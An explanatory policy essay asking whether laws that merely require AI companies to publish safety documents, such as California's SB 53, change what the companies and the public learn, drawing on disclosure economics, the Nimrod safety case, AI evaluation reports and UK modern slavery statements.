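# Do laws that only require a safety document to exist change what AI labs learn?

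## What an existence requirement is, and what a safety document can teach

Some laws require companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to publish documents about the safety of their models. California's SB 53, one of the first in the United States, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what they find, but it sets no standard for how good the assessments must be. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) describes the theory behind such laws: once the information is out, investors, customers and the public will punish careless companies, so the state need not intervene directly. But a company that must publish something, and may have to answer for it in court, could say as little as possible, or stop looking for problems it would have to describe. The question is whether a duty to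 publish changes what AI companies learn about their own systems, and what others learn from the documents.

Take an invented company that tests a new model on 120 questions about failed virology experiments. Before the test, its staff write down a threshold: a score under 60%, about what science undergraduates manage, would be strong evidence that the model cannot give expert help in a laboratory. The model scores 71%. The company could publish this:

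> We set a threshold of 60% before the test. The model answered 71% of the 120 questions correctly, so the test does not rule out expert-level help. We ran it once and have not yet done the follow-up study that such a score calls for.

Or it could publish this:

> We evaluated the model rigorously for biological risks, in line with industry best practice, and are confident that our safeguards are appropriate to its capabilities.

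Both texts describe the same work. A biologist could argue with the first one, perhaps because the questions were too easy to mean much, and could ask a year later what became of the follow-up study. It is hard to see what score would have stopped the company from publishing the second. (The threshold is modelled on a sample text by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), whose *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models.)

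Sentences of either sort can appear in several kinds of document. A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and intended it to be one or two pages long. A system card is a longer document that a company publishes when it releases a model, covering the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A risk report is a periodic document in which a company argues how large the current risks from its models are.

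### Four levels of duty

An existence requirement is a duty that a company meets by publishing or filing a document, whatever its quality. The vague text above would meet it, and so would a statement that the company does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), argues that nothing in the Californian law stops a large developer from making such a statement.

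A content requirement obliges a company to fill in specified fields or answer specified questions in the document. If a law required the number of test questions, the score and the threshold, the vague text would fail at once. But a company can fill in every field and still have tested badly, with ten easy questions, a generous threshold and a comfortable result. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their own standard has this limit, since its 28 criteria assess the quality of the reporting and not the quality of the tests.

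In an adequacy review, a court or regulator judges whether the document is good enough. A reviewer could reject the ten-question test as too thin to support any conclusion, and would reject the vague text because it contains no evidence. But a reviewer who has only the document cannot find out whether the model scored 71%. That requires external verification, in which outsiders with access to the evidence check whether the document is true. An outsider who opened the invented company's files would find one test, one run and no follow-up, and would be unlikely to endorse the word "rigorously". The vague text therefore satisfies an existence requirement but would fail under each of the stricter duties.

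The levels do not always build on one another this neatly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit, as the paper uses the term, includes both. Someone who only verified claims could confirm every sentence of a document without checking whether the tests it describes were any good.

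For one British military aircraft, the Nimrod, a safety regime with sign-offs and audits came to work much like an existence requirement. On September 2, 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a Nimrod, an ageing Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The original manufacturers had charged several hundred thousand pounds for it, and it was signed off during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40% of the risks in the document had no proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He found that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at the process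 rather than the substance, and he called the result "paper safety". He still wanted to keep safety cases, which he thought invaluable when people used them properly.

Where a case falls on this scale therefore depends on what officials and auditors do as well as on the wording of the rule, and most real laws, including SB 53, mix the levels. The statute names topics that the documents must cover and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen's summary, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, adds that a developer must explain why it believes its measures are adequate. This is a content requirement rather than an adequacy review, because the developer has to give reasons but the statute, as Stanford Law School points out, never defines an adequate assessment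 against which anyone could judge them. The statute also doesn't provide for systematic checks on whether companies keep their word. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

This mixture makes it harder to tell which element caused an improvement. If judges in another field reject weak documents and the documents improve, that is evidence about adequacy review and should not be credited to the bare duty to publish. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, scores the elements separately, with one criterion for whether a disclosure duty exists, another for whether the government has issued specifications, templates or guidance, and a third for whether an authority has supervised, verified or enforced the duty since 2024.

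The mixture may also shape the wording, because a specific sentence is much more likely to turn out false than a vague one. Where a law punishes falsehood but asks for little detail, a cautious lawyer has a reason to prefer the invented company's second text to its first. Whether companies respond this way should be checked against the record.

### What the company learns and what readers learn

A duty to publish could cause a company to run tests it would otherwise have skipped, or to skip tests it would otherwise have run. It could also change how candidly staff record the results. Testing and candid recording both add to private learning, which is what the company finds out about its own product. Finally, the duty could change public learning, which is what readers outside the company can find out from the document.

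A company can learn about a risk while the public does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how ExxonMobil researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company's public statements described such projections as uncertain or speculative. The report states that it does not mean to ascribe the same motives to AI companies. In a case like ExxonMobil's, the company already has the knowledge, and a disclosure law has to make it public.

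The Nimrod case was worse, because the knowledge was not there to disclose. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew that it existed. If the ministry had published every page, the public would have read that the aircraft was safe. The people who commissioned the document were the first it misled. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that provides assurance even where it is unwarranted.

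AI documents contain smaller versions of both problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the documents that accompanied three leading models in spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google DeepMind had run the tests and published the scores, but its report didn't include the expert scores readers needed to make this comparison.

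In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, the problem may have started with the test itself. On a multiple-choice version of a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have reached its ceiling. If so, OpenAI's own staff learned less from it than they could have, and a more candid report would not have fixed that. There is no sign of evasion, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

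Public learning is much easier to study than private learning because anyone can collect and read the documents. Evidence of private learning is in test logs, emails, drafts and minutes, which outsiders see only if an auditor, a whistleblower or a court reveals them. US courts do this through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records, even embarrassing ones. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must issue a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to keep all relevant records. Legal privilege protects certain communications from discovery, mainly those in which a client seeks legal advice.

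These rules affect individual engineers. An engineer who types "the model failed the biology test" into a chat window creates a record that an opponent may read to a jury. The same words in a request for advice to the company's lawyer may be kept out of court, though the other side can still ask about the failed test itself. An engineer who knows this may telephone instead. The company's knowledge of the failure then rests with two people and may be lost when they leave.

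### Vagueness, defensive length and legal sanitizing

A safety document can teach readers little for different reasons. Vagueness means the document contains too little information, as in the invented company's second text. Defensive length means it contains too much, because its writers want it to survive a challenge. The 71% then appears on page 214, among the results of ninety harmless tests. Legal sanitizing means removing damaging statements, as when the company publishes the specific text but cuts the sentence about the missing follow-up study.

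One sign of vagueness is boilerplate, standard wording that could appear unchanged in many companies' documents. Another is missing detail, which Reed and colleagues measured by checking the three reports against the STREAM criteria. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 reached at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. None of the three stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions, though Reed and colleagues had picked these reports because they were among the most detailed available.

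All three, however, date from before California's SB 53 took effect, so its requirement cannot have caused the gaps. To show that an existence requirement causes vagueness, researchers would need to compare the same companies before and after it took effect, or companies subject to it with similar ones that are not.

A safety document's length is weaker evidence of defensive writing than it seems. Haddon-Cave found military safety cases repetitive and impenetrable, with as much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones, but he attributed much of their length to consultants justifying their fees. A complicated system may also need a long document. The evidence for defensiveness is stronger when documents grow after courts start to reject short ones, and when the added pages answer objections an opponent might raise without making the main risks easier to find. Testimony from the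 people who drafted the documents would also help.

Sanitizing is the hardest of the three to detect, because a document still looks complete after someone has skilfully removed the bad news. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about AI systems rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Proving it requires comparing two versions, such as a draft and the published text, or a test log and its summary. The effect on learning also depends on which document omits the finding. If lawyers cut it from the published system card, the company still knows about it. If staff leave it out of the internal report for fear of legal discovery, the managers who decide on the release may never see it, and private learning suffers as well.

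Even two versions of a safety document may not show why a company removed a passage. Some details of biological tests could help an attacker, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reserves specific model vulnerabilities for private disclosure. An outside reader can't tell whether a biosecurity expert or a lawyer cut a paragraph. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the company shows the missing detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement about it. Some suspicion is reasonable when a company withholds the detail and offers no such statement. Drafts with the lawyers' comments would be better evidence, but they are among the records that privilege is most likely to keep out of discovery.

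## Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company that never runs a test has no bad result to publish, soften or remove. Since the 1980s, economists have asked whether disclosure laws lead companies to avoid testing, mostly with drugs, cars and household goods in mind. Their work starts from an argument that such laws should be unnecessary.

### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with even three apples in it he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it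 holds exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with his words, he does best to state the exact number.

In a market with many sellers, the seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand apart from the others. The next best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this unraveling, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, explains it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything.

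A reader who applied this logic to the previous section's vague text about rigorous evaluation and industry best practice would assume that the model had answered all 120 virology questions correctly. The true score of 71% was bad news, but less alarming than a perfect score, so the company should have published it. If unraveling worked for AI safety, a law that only required a safety document to exist would be harmless but pointless.

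Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several of them look doubtful for AI. One is that sellers have complete information about their own products. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating AI capabilities as nascent, and notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after a company has deployed a system. An AI company may therefore not know everything its system can do, and if it stays silent, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is hiding something or doesn't know. Milgrom recognized this difficulty, and his result requires the buyer to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

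Sellers' statements must also be checkable. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. The word "rigorously" is also too vague to verify.

Treating silence as a sign of bad news also assumes that disclosure has no downside. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that descriptions of a company's safeguards, like the details of biological tests, could help attackers, so a company may stay silent even when it has no bad news to hide.

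Another assumption is that buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality. A firm that buys an AI coding assistant bears almost none of the harm if a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen, so it may pay little to lower that risk. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette manufacturers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. An AI company that explained in detail how its model might help a terrorist could similarly frighten customers away from AI models in general, including its own.

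Finally, readers have to draw the right conclusion when information is withheld. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments, which Public Citizen describes in *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*. People with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, and the receivers could think too highly of what they hadn't been told about.

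Even suspicious readers have limited time. In one version of Milgrom's sales encounter, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly guesses that the rest are no better than the worst of these, but never learns how bad they are. Someone who skims a long system card is in roughly the same position.

### When finding out is a choice

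Grossman's seller has already counted. If counting costs money, or if the seller would rather not know, a disclosure law affects whether the seller counts as well as whether they disclose the result. According to Dranove and Jin, *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) and *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) showed that sellers may collect less information if they have to disclose it. Dranove and Jin's example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.

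Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. In their model, each firm sells a product that causes an amount of harm, h, which the firm doesn't know but can pay to find out. Buyers know how harm varies across products but can't see whether a particular firm has tested. A firm's profit, π, falls as buyers expect more harm.

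Suppose the law makes firms reveal whatever they know, and the state can enforce this. Buyers then assume that a silent firm didn't test, and they expect average harm from its product. Testing is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the firm, which is its average profit if it learns and reveals the harm h, minus its profit if everyone assumes the average. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this is positive, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. Firms therefore still test under a mandate if the test is cheap enough.

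Without the mandate, a firm reveals h only if it is lower than the harm that buyers expect from silent firms. This makes testing worth more than it is under the mandate. A firm with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from firms that never tested, so the bad result hurts it less. A firm that skips the test does worse than it would under the mandate, because buyers suspect it of hiding something. A well-enforced disclosure law removes this suspicion from firms that chose not to test.

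Even so, Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandate gives buyers the bad news that firms would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more good news. In an earlier paper, Shavell finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, some of which is only foreknowledge that creates no value, and he concludes that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that if owners know something about an asset before they investigate it, a mandate no longer gives the ideal outcome, and voluntary disclosure can do better. AI companies are probably in that position, since engineers who have worked with a model for months will have suspicions about it before anyone runs a formal test.

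Polinsky and Shavell also leave out a firm's ability to make its product safer after testing it, which may matter most for AI. In their model, firms decide how carefully to make the product before they learn how dangerous it is, so a bad result can change the price but not the product. An AI company that finds a hazard before release can retrain the model, add a safeguard or delay the release. What it learns privately can then protect people who never read anything it publishes.

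### A worked example

Suppose a test costs a company $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a hazard. Knowing about the hazard is worth $30 million to the company, which can fix it before it causes an accident. Publishing the finding costs the company $50 million in lost customers, lawsuits and official attention, or $15 million if the wording is vague. If the test finds nothing, the company gains nothing.

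| Rule | Payoff if it tests | Payoff if it doesn't | Does it test? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to publish | 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 4 | 0 | Yes | Nothing |
| Must publish what it knows, in full | 0.2 × (30 − 50) − 2 = −6 | 0 | No | Nothing, as there is no finding |
| Must publish, but may be vague | 0.2 × (30 − 15) − 2 = 1 | 0 | Yes | Little |
| Must publish in full, and pays a penalty of 7 for not testing | −6 | −7 | Yes | The full result |

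Under the duty to publish in full, the company can skip the test and truthfully write that it knows of no such hazard. Neither the public nor the company learns anything, although the company would have tested without the duty.

This is strategic ignorance, which means staying uninformed on purpose because knowledge would bring a duty or some other burden. The company in the example would refuse even a free test, since 0.2 × (30 − 50) is still −4, so it isn't refusing just to save money on testing. One rough way to look for strategic ignorance in practice is to see whether a company turns down tests that someone else offers to run and pay for. A refusal isn't proof, because the company may have other reasons, such as security or the demands on its staff.

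In Polinsky and Shavell's model, no firm would refuse a free test, even under a mandate, because firms profit from good news. The company in the example does not. If publishing a clean result earned it more than 7.5, it would test even under the full duty, because its 80% chance of a clean result would make the expected gain more than 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. So the example only works if bad news hurts a company much more than good news helps it. That seems plausible for biological weapons, where a clean result wins few customers and a bad one could lead the authorities to intervene. It is less plausible for reliability or data security, which business customers themselves care about.

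The figure of 50 may also be too high for a hazard that the company has already fixed, because announcing that it found and removed a hazard is fairly good advertising. The conflict is likely to be sharpest over hazards that the company can't fix without delaying or weakening the product, since publication then reveals a danger that remains.

### What vagueness buys

With these numbers, the company tests as long as publication costs it less than 20. At 20, the expected gain from testing, 0.2 × (30 − 20), only equals the cost of the test. A regulator who knew these numbers could require as much detail as possible while keeping the cost of publication below 20. But no regulator knows them, and companies that want to publish less have an incentive to exaggerate that cost. Still, if a regulator can't make companies test, allowing some vagueness in what they publish may help them keep learning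 about their own systems, though everyone else would learn less.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, reach a similar conclusion about hidden results. A firm in their model decides how much to invest in a test, which may come out positive, negative or inconclusive. The firm can hide a negative result, but an agency may find out and fine it. Stricter enforcement reduces hiding, but it also reduces testing, including tests whose results the firm would have reported honestly. This is partly because the public trusts a firm that reports no result more when inspectors have found nothing, so a firm that doesn't test does better than before. The best policy may therefore leave some selective reporting in place, and in some cases more inspection does harm even if it costs nothing.

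Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find a related effect, in which a company discloses less good news when investors can sue it for hiding bad news. But they also conclude that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors, so their model is not a general argument for leniency.

Recent writing on AI describes the same trade-off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses reviews by outside evaluators whom a developer hosts. Developers may be more willing to let evaluators in if they publish nothing, but then outsiders can't judge the review or publicly press the developer to deal with its findings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* says developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to weak safeguards, and suggests that high-level summaries would reduce the risk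 to their reputations. But it describes most of the risks of disclosure as minimal or manageable, which implies that the 50 is really a much smaller number. Nobody seems to have estimated that number for an actual AI company, so the theory can show that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

There are also ways to lower the cost of disclosure without making documents vague. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, which would protect companies from some liability for what they report. They also supported sharing the details only with trusted technical bodies, similar to the private tier in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme. Suppose a full but confidential report to a regulator costs the company 15, the same as a vague public one. The company still tests and the public still learns little, but the regulator now knows what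 the test found. Where confidential reporting is possible, there is much less reason to accept vague documents.

### Other reasons to test

Companies test for commercial reasons as well as to find hazards. A company that tests whether a model can solve laboratory problems also learns what it can sell to laboratories. If the test in the example were worth more than 6 commercially whatever its result, the company would run it under the full duty to publish. This reply is convincing for tests of general capability, but weaker for a test of whether a model deceives its operators, or for an expensive follow-up study once a first result looks worrying.

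Liability can also give a company a motive to test. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because buyers know they will be compensated and don't need the information, while the company wants it to predict its own costs. For AI, this would require victims to trace the harm to a particular model and the company to have enough money to pay, and neither is certain in a catastrophe.

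Reputation could replace the penalty in the table. If customers and journalists punished a company for not testing, and this cost it more than 6, the company would test. But they would have to know that it hadn't tested, and an existence requirement may make that harder to see, because every company now publishes a document and none stands out by publishing nothing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't establish whether a firm holds information about its risks, but that the state can, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Another solution is to make the decision to test visible in advance, as registries do for clinical trials.

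The most direct reply is to require the tests themselves. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, it should also require disclosure, which then wouldn't discourage testing. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do this, and the existing duties they cite are limited. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but don't have to test them for a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

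A company that has to test will also prefer a test that finds little. Suppose a weak test costs 0.5 and detects an existing hazard only one time in ten. The chance of a bad result falls from 20% to 2%, and the company's payoff is 0.02 × (30 − 50) − 0.5 = −0.9, compared with −6 from the thorough test. The company also avoids the penalty for not testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a public version of this called "safetywashing", in which organisations satisfy formal metrics that do little for safety. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard.

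To make the company in the example choose the thorough test, the regulator would have to penalize it by more than 5.1 for running the weak one. That requires someone who can tell the two tests apart, and the people who design such tests still disagree about what they measure.

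## Modern slavery statements in the UK, a duty met by publishing

Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015, the British law on forced labour in supply chains, is the closest real example of a pure existence requirement. It only requires companies to publish a statement every year. They don't have to check their supply chains, so a regulator doesn't have to tell a thorough check from a weak one.

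The duty covers companies and partnerships, including foreign ones, that do business in the UK, supply goods or services and have a turnover of at least £36 million. Each must describe the steps it took during the financial year to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its business and supply chains, or state that it took none. Section 54 lists six topics that a statement "may include":

- the organisation's structure and supply chains
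- its policies on slavery
- its due diligence, meaning the procedures by which it checks itself and its suppliers
- where the risks are and how it manages them
- how effective its efforts are, measured by indicators of its own choosing
- staff training

The formal rules are stricter. A company's board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the homepage must link to it in a prominent place. A company without a website has 30 days to send a copy to anyone who asks in writing. But a board could approve the following sentence, publish it with a director's signature and comply in full:

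> In the last financial year, we took no steps to prevent slavery or human trafficking in our business or supply chains.

The government's explanatory notes to the Modern Slavery Act 2015 confirm that section 54 requires no action beyond preparing the statement.

If a company publishes nothing, the government can ask the High Court for an injunction ordering it to comply. A company that defied the order could face an unlimited fine, according to *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*, a summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Amendments to the Modern Slavery Act 2015* notes that no home secretary has used this power. Lawmakers expected consumers and civil society groups to use the statements to hold big businesses to account, as Hsin and Pietropaoli explain in *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act*.

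California already had a similar law, the Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010, which took effect in January 2012. It applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide sales above $100 million. They must say whether they verify their supply chains, audit suppliers, make direct suppliers certify their materials, hold staff and contractors to company standards, and train employees. The content requirement is light, since a company must address all five points but may answer "no" to each. The remedy is again an injunction.

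### What companies published

Most large companies complied, though they had little to fear if they didn't. *Mandated Social Disclosure*, a study of the Californian law, examined the websites of 105 retailers in the first ten days of January 2012 and found disclosures on 87 of them. The most detailed UK study is *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK 2022* (Young and Gad, 2022), commissioned by the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates corporate reporting. It examined 100 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, all subject to section 54, and found that 12% had no statement. Smaller and less visible companies may well do worse.

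The statements themselves were much less impressive. Young and Gad's analysts rated 90 aspects of each company's reporting as full, moderate, or absent or immaterial. Full disclosure was most common for policies, at 46% of companies, and least common for effectiveness, at 17%. For risk assessment, it was 36%. In California, most of the retailers that disclosed anything mentioned all five required points, but only four retailers wrote about all five extensively.

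Young and Gad also found that companies were more likely to say they had a procedure than to say what they had found through it or what they did next.

| What companies reported doing | Share | What they reported about the results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing slavery risks in their supply chain | 70% | Sufficient detail on the risks there | 40% |
| Assessing slavery risks in their own business | 55% | Clear detail on the risks there | 29% |
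| Monitoring suppliers, with results | 57% | Working with suppliers to improve labour practices | 15% |
| Using at least one performance indicator, with reasons | 39% | Results measured against the indicators | 25% |

Many companies were vague even about basic policies, such as whether they allow employers to withhold wages or charge workers recruitment fees. Longer statements were not reliably better, and some of the longest were mostly boilerplate. The analysts judged only 36% of the statements clear and easy to read.

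The statements did improve somewhat. Young and Gad adapted a scoring template that a human rights organisation had applied to the 100 largest listed companies in 2018. Their sample scored higher on most topics, even though it included smaller companies, which tend to disclose less. The law had not changed in the meantime, so something else, perhaps practice or outside pressure, must explain the improvement.

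The same two researchers later built a software tool and used it to score the statements of the FTSE 350, an index of large London-listed companies, as they stood in March 2025. *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement* (Gad and Young, 2026) reports that companies averaged almost 90% for describing their policies, governance and commitments, but 37% for evidence that they had carried them out. The article advertises the tool. Its scores follow the same pattern as the 2022 percentages, though the two aren't comparable because the earlier figures count companies rather than average their marks. Gad and Young add that companies often do more than their statements show, so a poor statement doesn't prove that a company has done nothing.

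The law allows a company to state that it did nothing, but almost no company seems to want to use this option. Stuart Bell, of the consultancy Ergon Associates, reported that none of the statements in an early sample of 150 did so. Such an admission would be unusually informative for readers. A company that has done very little can instead describe a policy, which makes it look much like a company that has done a lot and written it up badly.

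How much text companies copy from one year to the next is less clear. Bell compared his sample with a similar one from the year before, and Young and Gad compared theirs with the 2018 results, but neither tracked how individual companies' wording changed over time. Software could do this fairly easily. Nersessian (2022) has already turned to machine learning because there are too many statements for people to read.

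### Did companies look any harder?

A duty to reveal bad news can discourage a company from looking for it, as the previous section described. Section 54 should have little of this effect because it doesn't require a company to reveal what it finds. A clothing company that discovers forced labour at a spinning mill can publish a statement about its training courses and leave out the mill. For the same reason, the law gives the company little incentive to inspect the mill.

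Most research on the Act can't show whether companies' behaviour changed, because it relies on the statements companies publish. A better test would compare supplier inspections before and after 2015 at companies just above and just below the £36 million threshold. Neither Young and Gad nor *Mandated Social Disclosure* makes this kind of comparison. The research shows little impact even on transparency, according to *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, a 2026 brief from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law.

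The number of companies that disclose finding modern slavery comes closer to measuring private learning. IEMA's *Just one in four global companies disclose finding modern slavery* (2025) reports that the investment manager CCLA assessed the 100 largest listed companies in the world that sell goods or services in the UK, and only 23 disclosed that they had found a case in the previous year. The other 77 may not have looked, may have looked badly, or may have found cases without disclosing them. It is hard to believe that they had nothing to find, since the foreword to Young and Gad's study puts the number of victims working in the private sector worldwide at about 16 million.

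The government has tried to make such findings less embarrassing. In its updated guidance, *Transparency in supply chains*, the Home Office asks businesses to be open about the cases they find so that others can learn from them. According to the University of Liverpool, whose researchers had made the same point, the minister Jess Phillips explained at the 2025 launch why a statement that reports no cases should count against a company. If investors agreed, a company that found forced labour and dealt with it would look better to them than one that found nothing. But the guidance can't compel a company to report a case.

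Share prices offer a little indirect evidence. *Shareholder wealth effects of modern slavery regulation* found no unusual returns overall for affected UK companies around eight events in the Act's adoption, although companies with a record of tackling slavery risk did better than others. *Mandated Social Disclosure* found that retailers' shares fell significantly as California's law passed, especially those of larger companies and of clothing and footwear retailers. Investors there apparently expected the exposure to be costly. Neither result shows whether companies inspected more factories.

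The best argument that the Act changed companies internally is that directors had to sign the statements. Innovation Forum's *Three things the Modern Slavery Act has achieved*, written two years after the Act became law, argues that the signed statements often brought the issue to boardrooms for the first time. This is plausible, and Young and Gad found a board member's signature on 92% of statements. Yet only 15% of the same companies discussed modern slavery among the principal risks in their annual reports, where raising it was optional. Young and Gad concluded that many companies treated the statements as a compliance exercise.

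### What investors and campaigners could use

A thin statement might still be useful if it gives outsiders a reason to ask for more, and investors have used the statements this way. Gad and Young describe a CCLA-led coalition of 70 institutional investors, with £19.3 trillion under management, that publicly ranks large companies on their handling of modern slavery. CCLA's *Modern Slavery UK Benchmark* records that 68 of the ranked companies engaged with the assessment. In *What the 2025 CCLA Modern Slavery UK benchmark reveals*, the anti-slavery charity Unseen sees progress in some areas, though it also advertises that five of the ten most improved companies work with the charity. Public bodies also use the statements as evidence when they vet suppliers.

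Gad and Young's scores fit the idea that scrutiny helps. Makers and sellers of everyday goods such as food, whom investors have watched most closely, averaged 59% for evidence of due diligence. Technology companies averaged 22%, the lowest of any sector, and only one of the 18 in the index scored above 40%. But food companies also depend more on manual labour and have more to report. Young and Gad gave both explanations for a similar pattern in 2022. *Mandated Social Disclosure* also found that clothing and footwear retailers, which have riskier supply chains, wrote more than other retailers. These comparisons can't separate the effect of scrutiny from that of risk.

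The counter-argument is partly right. A public statement from every large company gave investors a common starting point, and they might have found it harder to rank companies without one. But the investors added the criteria and the power to embarrass companies that did badly, and section 54 provides neither. Thousands of companies publish statements each year, and most are too small to interest a coalition of global investors.

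Campaigners, who were expected to put the statements to use, have been less satisfied. When the government announced a stricter regime in November 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *One step closer to corporate responsibility*, welcomed it on behalf of the campaign group Labour Behind the Label as an admission that companies can't "mark their own homework". Direct questions don't always get answers either. UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026) recounts that a representative of the Chinese fashion company Shein repeatedly declined to confirm to a parliamentary committee whether its products contained Chinese cotton.

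### From publishing to checking

Reform took a long time. A review for the home secretary recommended changes to section 54 in 2019, and a House of Lords committee did so again in 2024. BIICL notes that the government accepted most of the recommendations but at first acted only on those that needed no legislation. In 2021, for example, it opened a voluntary online registry for companies. A year later, Young and Gad found that 72% of their sample had joined, but only 14% of those companies linked to a statement for 2021, while the rest linked to older ones.

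The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which the government introduced on June 30, 2026, would change section 54 to require specific content in statements. Clifford Chance's *Proposed reforms to strengthen corporate reporting under UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026) explains that the suggested topics would become compulsory and that signatories would have to declare the statement accurate. The government could also fine a company up to £1 million or 1% of its turnover, whichever is greater. The bill passed the House of Commons and reached the Lords on November 18, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

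The new list has a gap, however. Skadden's *Proposed Amendments to the UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026) points out that a company must identify the risky parts of its supply chain and say how it assessed them, or explain why it made no assessment. A company that checks may therefore have to publish unwelcome findings, which it could avoid by not checking and giving a reason. If giving a reason proves easy and has few consequences, the revised law could discourage checking more than the original did, since the original never required anyone to name a risk. BIICL expects more companies to publish under the Bill but doubts that the statements will get much better.

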